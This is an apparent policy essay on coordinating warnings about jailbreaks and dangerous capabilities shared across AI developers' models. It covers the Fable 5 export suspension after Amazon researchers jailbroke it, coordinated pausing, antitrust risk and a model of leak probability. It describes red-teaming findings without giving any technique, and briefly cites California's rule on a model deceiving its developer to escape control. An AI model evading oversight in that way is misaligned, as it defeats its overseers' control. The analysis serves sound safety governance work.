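Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the announcement also left unclear which AI developers would take part, how long participants would keep a finding to themselves, and whether a software company could warn customers outside the programme. CERT/CC publishes its answers to most such questions, so vendors know what to expect before a case begins. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

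Gold Eagle could still be useful after a class-wide cyber finding. If several models become able to find a certain kind of flaw, the affected programs need to be repaired, and the clearinghouse exists to get that done. It would receive a warning rather than bring the AI developers together.

Section 3 of the order is closer to what a capability coordinator needs. It calls for a classified process to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also help choose those partners. By its own terms, the section cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for new models.

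Testing several companies' models on the same benchmark is a good way to discover that they share a capability. The order also allows officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". If three companies' models reached the threshold within a month, the NSA could tell all three, and perhaps a fourth whose model was close to reaching it. But the order doesn't require the NSA to tell anyone, and the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities.

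Companies outside the process may not know how it works. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government had not published the framework and had largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave big companies. Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing a test would help people prepare for it. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who receives a warning, and open-weight developers need to know those rules more than most because they can't withdraw a model after release.

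Hersman begins her case for a fusion center by noting that the order concentrates on cyberattacks. She expects biology to be harder. Cyberattacks are common, so companies and officials are experienced in sharing information about them, but biological attacks are rare and no such arrangements exist. Meanwhile, models are advancing. On one 2025 benchmark, a frontier model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, although Hersman points out that the benchmark measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

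A developer can find out what information its model can provide but usually can't find out which groups are trying to use it. Intelligence agencies may know about those groups but not about the model, and much of what they know is classified. A fusion center could combine both kinds of information to help a coordinator decide how urgent a finding is. It would be less suited to dealing with DeepSeek or Mistral, because agencies are unlikely to share secrets with foreign companies. Hersman cites similar ideas from other think tanks, including a proposal for a single federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks.

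### The private candidates

The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would come closest to a CERT/CC for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year from finders whose identity it had checked, and grade the reports on a scale written with the developers' help. Outside specialists would judge any hazardous answers the jailbreaks produced. The clearinghouse would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for repairs. It would also help the developers share defences, for example by storing examples they could use to train their classifiers. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund the developers supply, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occurred and how quickly each company fixed them.

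Those figures would be valuable because nobody outside the companies can now compare their repair times. If finders could report to every developer at once and still be paid, they would also no longer have to choose between collecting OpenAI's reward and warning its rivals. The developers' money is a smaller threat to independence than it may seem, because one company would find it hard to quietly influence a clearinghouse that published every company's record, provided that several companies paid and none could withdraw its share over a bad result.

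But the proposal covers jailbreaks in models that the public can already use. A developer that found a dangerous capability during training would have no obvious reason to report it to the clearinghouse, and the finding might apply to a rival's unreleased model. A finder's legal protection would come mainly from contracts, which would bind only the companies that signed them. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves.

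The Standards Authority has more powerful backers, but its purpose is less certain. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

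The loss of oversight matters because FINRA's power comes largely from law. Most US brokers that deal with the public must belong to it, and a federal regulator supervises its work. A voluntary body could expel a developer that ignored a warning, but the developer could still sell its model. The reports Stan summarises do not explain what powers the new body would have.

The Authority's planned work would still help a coordinator. As Stan describes the plan, its standards would cover how companies test a model before release, how they report safety incidents and how outside auditors become certified. A common test would address part of the evaluation gap by making results from different companies' models comparable. Certified auditors could repeat a finding without each negotiating access. But common tests and certified auditors would not make the Authority a coordinator. Because three large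 companies founded it without government oversight, it would also have to work hard to convince their smaller competitors that its warnings were not intended to slow them down.

### Dividing the work

The requirements conflict, so a single body may never meet them all. The NSA can keep secrets, but its mission makes foreign developers wary. The Forum's members speak fairly freely because most of the world isn't represented there. CERT/CC can write to almost anyone, partly because it handles few secrets as dangerous as a recipe for a weapon.

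The hypothetical biology laboratory could use several of these organisations. CAISI or AISI could repeat the laboratory's 40 questions on models with their safeguards off, in secure conditions and with specialists to mark the answers. CERT/CC, or the independent clearinghouse if somebody builds it, could then notify the developers of all six models without sending them the full answers. Forum members could exchange defences among themselves and pass anything useful to the coordinator, who could share it with developers outside the Forum.

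This arrangement would let each body do what it does best, but more people would know the secret. One organisation would need to be clearly in charge, or each might assume that another had told the developer of model E. CERT/CC seems the best choice for shared jailbreaks because it already operates and has contacts at the companies. For a capability, there is a stronger case for the government office that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, since someone must order tests, protect the people who run them and alert agencies. That office should be allowed to delegate contact with foreign developers to an outside body they are more likely to trust.

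### Asking developers to pause

After reaching the developers, a coordinator must decide what to ask of them. It could ask them to run a test and report the result, which takes little effort. It could also ask them to strengthen safeguards, restrict who may use a model, or delay a release. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) examines the most demanding request, that developers stop some of their research and development together.

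Their scheme begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work. The other developers are told that a dangerous capability has been found, and they pause related work, even though no one has yet shown that their models share the problem. They study the capability, put precautions in place and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes a developer stop:

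| Version | Why developers pause | Main difficulty for a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The public has to know about the danger |
| Collective agreement | They have promised one another to pause under set conditions | Antitrust law, and a temptation to write easy tests |
| Single auditor | They have agreed to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests | The auditor needs deep access to every company |
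| Legal requirement | The law makes them test and pause | Legislation takes time and stops at the border |

The voluntary version is hard to combine with an embargo because the public can't press developers to pause over a capability that the coordinator is keeping secret, and announcing the capability would also inform attackers. A promise between companies doesn't depend on public pressure, but if each company tests its own models, it will be tempted not to report a failure that would stop its own work. A shared auditor removes some of that temptation and makes the results comparable. The coordinator could be that auditor, since it would already know which models had failed.

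A pause also gives developers that have not agreed to it time to catch up. The best open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, so a three-month pause by the leading companies could use up between 43 and 75 per cent of their lead if everyone else carried on at the same speed. That might be worthwhile if they spent the time strengthening safeguards or repairing critical software, but it would achieve little if they only waited. A pause in biology would have to last much longer to allow for developing a vaccine, which would give rivals outside the agreement more time.

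Pausing research suits a capability that has just appeared in an unreleased model better than one the public can already use. If five public models have the capability, stopping work on the next generation leaves those five available. The coordinator could instead ask each developer to withhold new models with the capability, and restrict existing ones, until its safeguards had withstood a set amount of expert attack. This would target the danger more directly and let the developer's other research continue.

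### Antitrust law

Asking competitors to slow down together also raises a legal problem. US antitrust law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts are especially strict about agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, and usually don't consider whether they did any good. When competitors exchange information, courts generally weigh the benefits and harms, but they can also treat the exchange as evidence of a secret agreement.

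*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies all of these as possible concerns when AI companies work together on safety. A joint pause looks most like a limit on output, since customers would have to wait for better models. A warning about a capability is easier to defend, but it could reveal what a rival is about to release. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may stop companies from cooperating. O'Brien and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that companies rarely shared test results, mainly because they were uncertain about antitrust law and feared losing trade secrets.

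Official advice has become more limited since then. In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice issued guidelines acknowledging that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that consumers can benefit. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2024. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law already allows.

The fear of legal action proved realistic in September 2026. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued them, alleging that the companies' leaders had effectively made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Sam Altman of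 OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

The claim is still only an allegation, and several people saying that something would be wise is not the same as a contract to do it. But the case is relevant to coordinated pausing because it challenges the kind of public support that even the voluntary version depends on. It is much less relevant to a private warning that a jailbreak works on four companies' models.

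Altman's view therefore seems right for most of what a coordinator does, but Amodei's request makes more sense for joint delays. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. There is a good precedent from 2014, when the two antitrust agencies stated that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. A similar statement could cover jailbreaks, test results and safeguards while leaving out prices, customers and release dates.

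Guidance tells companies what regulators are likely to do, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued in the September case. Only Congress could give dependable protection against such suits. But companies might use an exemption to delay products for commercial reasons and call the delay a safety measure. A narrow law could protect sending and receiving a warning without protecting any agreement about what to do next.

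Careful design can reduce the risk under existing law. The Forum's agreement helps by limiting which subjects members may share information about and how they may use it. A neutral intermediary can also help by removing details that competitors don't need. It could tell a developer, without giving names, that three other companies' models had passed a test. It could also collect each company's plans separately so that the others don't see them.

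CERT/CC's shared message board lets software vendors discuss a repair and agree on a date, which is harmless when the date is for a patch. But if AI developers respond to a dangerous capability by delaying a new model, the same discussion would reveal the most commercially sensitive date a developer has. A coordinator should therefore depart from current software practice by discussing release plans with each company separately, and use the shared board only for test methods and safeguards.

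Even then, a coordinator can't make an illegal agreement legal. If it told each company that the others had promised to delay, a court could treat the arrangement as a conspiracy with the coordinator at its centre. The safest course is to send every developer the same evidence and recommendation and let each decide alone. That makes the coordinator less useful, because a developer may be willing to act only if it knows its rivals will. The coordinator could still collect and check promises to repair safeguards, which restrict competition far less than promises to hold back a model. If only a joint delay would work, the developers would need a government order or a change in the law.

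## When and how governments are told

A government can order a delay that rival developers might not be able to lawfully agree on, but someone has to tell it about the danger first. In June 2026, senior US officials heard by telephone about a jailbreak in one developer's model. About a day later, the Commerce Department imposed controls that took the model off the market. As far as the public record shows, no independent tester had yet checked whether other companies' models could do the same thing.

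### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, AISI and private firms had tested those safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

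Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers got Fable to give information its safeguards should have withheld, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models.

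The warning may have been less accidental than that account suggests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Either way, Jassy had raised a concern about a whole class of models, but officials acted against one company.

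On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

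The Harvard Law Review identifies the order as an "is informed" licence requirement, which lets the department impose export controls by writing to a company. US rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access.

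The two sides were at an impasse by 16 June. Ten days later, the department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned on 1 July, after more than 18 days offline.

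### What the jailbreak showed

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Other officials described the order as a last resort. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first dismissed the problem as not real (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

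Both sides may be describing the same calls honestly. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and an official who wanted the model withdrawn could easily have taken that as a refusal. The officials also already had reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to Mythos beyond the 111 the administration had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, so the jailbreak was probably only part of the reason.

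Anthropic's main defence was that Fable had done nothing unusual. In the Amazon report, Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. These models included Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight other models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

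Anthropic is an interested party. It chose the models, ran the tests and had a product to get back on the market, and its announcement gives no success rates or number of attempts. Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's account. Katie Moussouris, who pioneered bug bounties, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request before the government acted. She judged in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable had done ordinary defensive work that every capable model needs to be able to do. She says in an Atlantic article, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her.

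Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris thought she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, which limits the letter's value as evidence about the jailbreak. The letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, was better informed than most. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that he had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and that the findings did not seem to him to be unique to Anthropic's models.

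No official published a test that contradicted these accounts, so Anthropic is probably right that other models shared the ability described in Amazon's report. Those models may not have matched Mythos, which could find several flaws and combine them into a complete attack on its own. Anthropic says the jailbreak never gave access to that ability.

The repair also raises doubts about how much the jailbreak mattered. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic's system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Opus answers, an attacker loses very little. Moussouris had predicted that trying to fix the jailbreak would only make the model worse for defenders.

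### Restricting one developer for a shared ability

Officials never publicly settled whether the case for restricting Fable rested on the ability in Amazon's report or on what else the jailbreak might unlock. If that ability was too dangerous for the public, they should have restricted GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as well.

Attackers who lost Fable could switch to another model, such as Kimi, whose developer is in China. Defenders lost more, because the order also cut Project Glasswing's partners off from Mythos, even though the jailbreak bypassed Fable's safeguards.

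The order was also poorly matched to the danger because it restricted people by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users that way, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British hospital lost access. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for publicly available AI systems. Members of Congress also questioned this new use of export controls in an 18 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

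Disclosure itself could suffer in the longer term. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. A company could also learn that reporting a jailbreak of a rival's model can take the rival's product off the market, while reporting a weakness common to everyone's models may put its own product at risk. There is no evidence that any of the callers in June wanted to hurt a rival, and Amazon, with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic, had good reason not to. But a coordinator can't count on every finder having such a large stake in the company it reports.

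Officials can reply that they had to act on what they knew. One told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. Even a small gap in Fable's safeguards was some evidence that users might reach the more dangerous ability the safeguards were meant to block. Semafor also reported that officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what they based this suspicion on, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised it with the company.

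This is a good argument for a short pause. Suppose each day offline does 1 unit of harm to customers and defenders, and each day online would do 50 units of harm if the jailbreak gave access to everything Mythos can do. A pause is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the jailbreak gives such access is above 2 per cent. An official who puts the chance at 5 per cent on Friday should pause the model. If tests over the weekend lower that estimate to 1 per cent, the official should let the model return on Monday.

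The argument therefore depends on someone running the tests quickly. Anthropic said on the night of the order that it had compared the reported ability with what other public models could do, including GPT-5.5, and CAISI could have repeated the comparison within days. But the department had no duty to ask CAISI to do so. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the rules did not require a review.

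### Developers first

A finder who tells the affected developers first gives them a chance to repair their safeguards before officials or attackers can react. Officials then receive a finding that several companies have tested, which should make them less likely to mistake a shared ability for one company's failure. The main risk is that developers will play down the finding or take too long. In June, Anthropic heard before the government did, but Jassy spoke to Bessent only two days after Fable's release, so the company had two days at most to respond.

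Telling companies first can also leave a government less informed than its rivals. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2018 that Intel had told Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, about serious flaws in its processors before it told the US government. These customers could help prepare repairs, but Chinese officials might have learned of the flaws from them before US agencies did.

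### Government first

The cryptography findings of 2026 are an example of the opposite order. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods secret.

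*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that progress on the mathematics behind encryption was much faster than they had expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is the closest real case so far to a dangerous capability shared by several developers' models.

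The government kept the secret from the summer until 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

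Telling the government first gave officials months to prepare and let them decide how to warn the public. No leak of the methods is known. But everyone who had not been told spent those months buying and planning systems without the information. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so they may eventually be able to read some of what people sent in that time.

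The announcement was also confusing. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption, and at first neither the agencies nor the companies explained whether the warning referred to that attack. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge the threat, while cryptocurrency prices plunged.

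Anthropic had handled that other attack more openly. It showed the results to outside cryptographers as well as the government, then published them, so independent experts could explain why the attack wasn't practical. Experts who haven't been shown the findings behind the December warning can't assess them in the same way. There is good reason to keep those findings secret, because publishing a practical attack on encryption in use could do great harm, but the secrecy means the public must rely on the companies and agencies to describe the danger accurately.

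The government also asked the companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws*, an AFP report carried by Gulf News, the joint statement suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic were still running tests.

### Telling everyone at once

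Telling all developers and agencies at the same time prevents any of them from gaining a head start and removes the suspicion that the finder favours one of them. It also means that the most people know the secret when it is most dangerous. A government may then restrict a model while its developer is still trying to reproduce the problem.

Recipients don't all need the same information. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose sending evidence of dangerous capabilities to government, other developers and independent experts. Only government would receive commercially sensitive details of how a company trains and uses its models. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. This would encourage companies to take part, but it would work poorly for a class-wide jailbreak, because a developer that has contributed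 nothing may have a model that needs fixing.

Kolt and colleagues also say that a government recipient needs the ability to protect secrets, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They suggest that different agencies might receive different kinds of reports. In June, the Treasury received the warning and Commerce issued the order. CAISI had the technical competence, but there is no public record of anyone asking it to test other companies' models before the order.

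For a shared jailbreak, the best compromise is probably to tell every affected developer and one government testing body on the same day. If Amazon had done this on 11 June, CAISI could have begun testing Fable, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 while Anthropic worked on its classifier. Senior officials would have learned from a short notice that a test was under way and when to expect the result. They could still have asked for a pause, but it would have had an end date.

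Governments should hear earlier about a dangerous capability that many models share, because developers can't repair it and agencies may have to protect other systems. If an attack has already begun, the finder should tell the authorities immediately, even if little testing has been done.

### What the law requires

The law left most of these choices to the companies. Amazon had no evident duty under the main AI laws to report Fable to anyone, and Anthropic and OpenAI probably did not have to report their cryptography findings as incidents. As of December 2026, the main rules mostly concern harm that has already happened and a developer's own models.

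| Rule | What a developer must report | To whom, and how quickly | Another developer's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | No duty |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | No duty, but anyone may report an incident |
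| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar safety incidents | The state, within 72 hours | No duty |
| Anthropic's promises of June 2026 | Significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse | The US government, with no fixed deadline | Unclear |

The EU rules come closest to covering a capability that has not yet hurt anyone. Developers must assess and reduce the dangers of models with "systemic risk", a category that normally depends on how much computing power went into training. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the AI Office a report on each such model's risks when they put it on the European market. Under the code, they have between two and 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm.

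None of this requires a developer to report what it discovers about a competitor. However, the Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk across the EU. A finder could take a result about many developers' models to this panel. The panel doesn't have to forward it, but the AI Office can investigate after an alert. The European Commission has had powers to enforce the rules since August 2026.

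SB 53 requires a developer to report only incidents involving "its" models. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm would not normally count. Harm is not required, however, when a model deceives its developer to escape control, provided that this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

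California also requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. These might have covered the cryptography work, which involved unreleased models, but a quarterly summary is a slow way to report that several companies may soon be able to break encryption. New York's deadline for reporting incidents will be shorter, though its law has the same basic limits.

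No federal statute imposes a comparable duty. Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, but the government seems to expect more than it has written down. After the Fable order, an official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. VandeHei reports that the government has since rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. This gives a company good reason to report on its own model, but the company has no instructions about reporting on other developers' models.

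Anthropic's promises are more specific. To get Fable back on the market, it offered officials expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, and promised to notify them of significant jailbreaks. The wording doesn't exclude jailbreaks in other companies' models, but the surrounding commitments concern Anthropic's own. In December, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, cited a "White House Accord" in which the frontier developers had committed to act responsibly and in the public interest, but that commitment is far too general to guide a developer that has evidence about a rival.

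Lawmakers could require a developer to tell an approved coordinator when it has good evidence that a serious finding applies to other companies' models. Companies might use this duty to make trouble for competitors. Limiting it to findings with a repeatable test would help. So would requiring the coordinator to check several models before any agency restricted one of them, unless an attack was already under way.

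### More than one government

Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement names only the US government as a recipient of their cryptography findings. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of them from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the affected algorithms. He said questions about who had made it were "for NSA".

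That channel kept the secret, but it let one government decide which others to tell and how much. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the most important British systems should change their encryption by the end of 2030, while Anthropic and OpenAI are changing theirs in the first half of 2027. Two technology companies can change their systems faster than a country can, so the later British date doesn't prove that Britain knows less. But governments outside the classified arrangement have even less information to use when setting their dates.

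A government that hears of a dangerous capability may respond in ways the finder did not intend, such as by restricting a model that other countries depend on. The June order made no exception for allies, not even Britain, whose AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe argued that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Officials abroad may now want early notice partly to prepare for Washington's response.

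A government may also exploit the finding. For the NSA, a weakness in widely used encryption is both a threat and an opportunity for spying. Whitehouse expected that criminals would be unable to use the discovery and that it would remain "the domain of national security", which suggests he thought some states might be able to use it. The United States has had a published procedure since 2017 for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work. It is unclear how that procedure would apply to an AI model's capability.

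The NSA's record in this case is fairly reassuring. According to VandeHei, it warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected. It also gave advice that, if followed, would make its own spying harder. But it did not identify the weaknesses, and outsiders can't tell how much of what it delayed or withheld was for defence and how much was for espionage.

The network of national AI institutes, which the United States, Britain, the EU and seven others launched in November 2024, has mainly worked on joint tests and common methods. Its members could help establish that a finding applies to several models, perhaps by asking them the same questions in different countries. Sending every member a working jailbreak would be much riskier, since each might have to share it with its own intelligence services.

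Ties between pairs of countries offer a narrower route. Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* describes a 2026 agreement for the two countries' AI institutes to work together. American and British testers already cooperate. A finder could report to CAISI and AISI on the same day so that neither government controlled the other's access. The finder could also ask both which agencies would see the report and when they would tell other countries. Neither body could promise that its government would never restrict or exploit what it learned.

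Existing alliances also leave out some countries whose companies build affected models. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable, but neither the network nor the classified channel between Washington and London includes China. China has its own rule requiring companies to report software flaws to the state.

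## How to warn everyone without helping the least careful developer

Because of China's reporting rule, a finder who warns a Chinese developer may also be warning the Chinese state. Any recipient may leak the notice, ignore it, or reveal the capability by repairing its own product before the others are ready. It may also learn from the notice that a dangerous capability is within reach and start working towards it. If the finder takes the precaution of telling only the careful developers, the careless developer's model becomes the easiest one to misuse.

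### Five ways a notice can do harm

| What the recipient does | Effect if the notice concerns a shared jailbreak | Effect if it concerns a shared capability |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks it | Attackers can use the jailbreak on every model not yet repaired | Attackers learn what to ask for, and no repair ends the danger |
| Ignores it | Attackers can keep using that developer's model | The developer may release a dangerous model without extra safeguards |
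| Acts too early | Usually little harm if the model is hosted | A sudden restriction or delayed release may hint at the finding |
| Passes it to a government | Spies can use the jailbreak until the developers block it | The government may seek the same ability for itself |
| Pursues the ability | Hardly applies | A dangerous model may arrive sooner |

Only the risk of pursuit is peculiar to capabilities, since no developer wants its own model to have a jailbreak.

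A warning can start such a pursuit even when everyone involved means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

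How much an AI developer learns from a notice depends on how surprising the ability is. A rival learns little if the ability came from general progress that everyone can follow on public tests. But if most researchers had thought it was years away, a rival who hears only that someone's model has it learns that the work is worth funding. O'Brien and colleagues say one benefit of their reporting plan is that it would show how AI capabilities are likely to develop, but a developer trying to catch up would value the same information.

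### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose recipient *i* leaks a notice with probability *p*ᵢ, and that the recipients' leaks are independent. The secret survives only if every recipient keeps it, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ),

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the recipients. The figures that follow are illustrative. Eight developers with a 2 per cent chance each give 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 per cent. Adding a ninth with a 20 per cent chance raises the total to 1 − (0.98⁸ × 0.8), or about 32 per cent. One careless developer thus adds more risk than the eight careful ones combined.

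The increase is about 17 percentage points rather than 20 because one of the other developers might already have leaked the secret. If the leaks are not independent, the total chance of a leak could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if the careful developers leak only when the ninth does, to 36 per cent, if no two developers ever leak together.

The coordinator has to set that extra risk against the good the ninth developer could do. Let *q* be the chance that it acts on the notice, *B* the harm averted if it does, and *L* the cost of a leak. The coordinator should tell it if

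*qB* > 0.17*L*.

If the developer has a 50% chance of acting on a warning, the warning is worth giving only if the harm averted is more than about a third of the harm a leak would cause.

For a shared jailbreak, *B* can be large even if only one model is left unrepaired, because attackers can switch to it. Suppose a leak would cause 100 units of harm, and attackers could do 80 units with the ninth model alone. An even chance of a repair is then worth 40 units, well above the 17 units of added risk. If the ninth model is so weak that attackers could do only 20 units of harm with it, the notice is worth 10 units, and the coordinator should hold it back.

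A notice about a capability may help the developer build it. If the notice raises the chance of that by *k*, and building the capability would cause harm *D*, the condition becomes *qB* > 0.17*L* + *kD*. *k* is close to zero when the developer's model already has the capability, but *kD* may outweigh everything else if the model is a year behind.

Even a developer that is likely to find the capability anyway should not always be told about it. If the developer would be just as likely to leak the information and just as likely to act after finding the capability alone, a high chance of rediscovery reduces the harm and the benefit of the notice in the same proportion, so it doesn't change whether to send one.

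The chance of rediscovery strengthens the case for warning a developer that would handle its own discovery worse than a warning. A company may advertise an ability it found itself but keep quiet about a danger it learned of under an embargo. Suppose the ninth developer has a 60 per cent chance of finding the capability alone, and if it did, would have a 30 per cent chance of revealing it and only a 25 per cent chance of acting on the danger. Without a notice, the chance of a leak is already 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 per cent, so a notice adds less than 2 points to the total risk. The notice also raises the chance that the developer acts from 15 to 50 per cent. Leaving *kD* aside, the harm averted now has to exceed only about 5 per cent of the harm a leak would cause, instead of a third.

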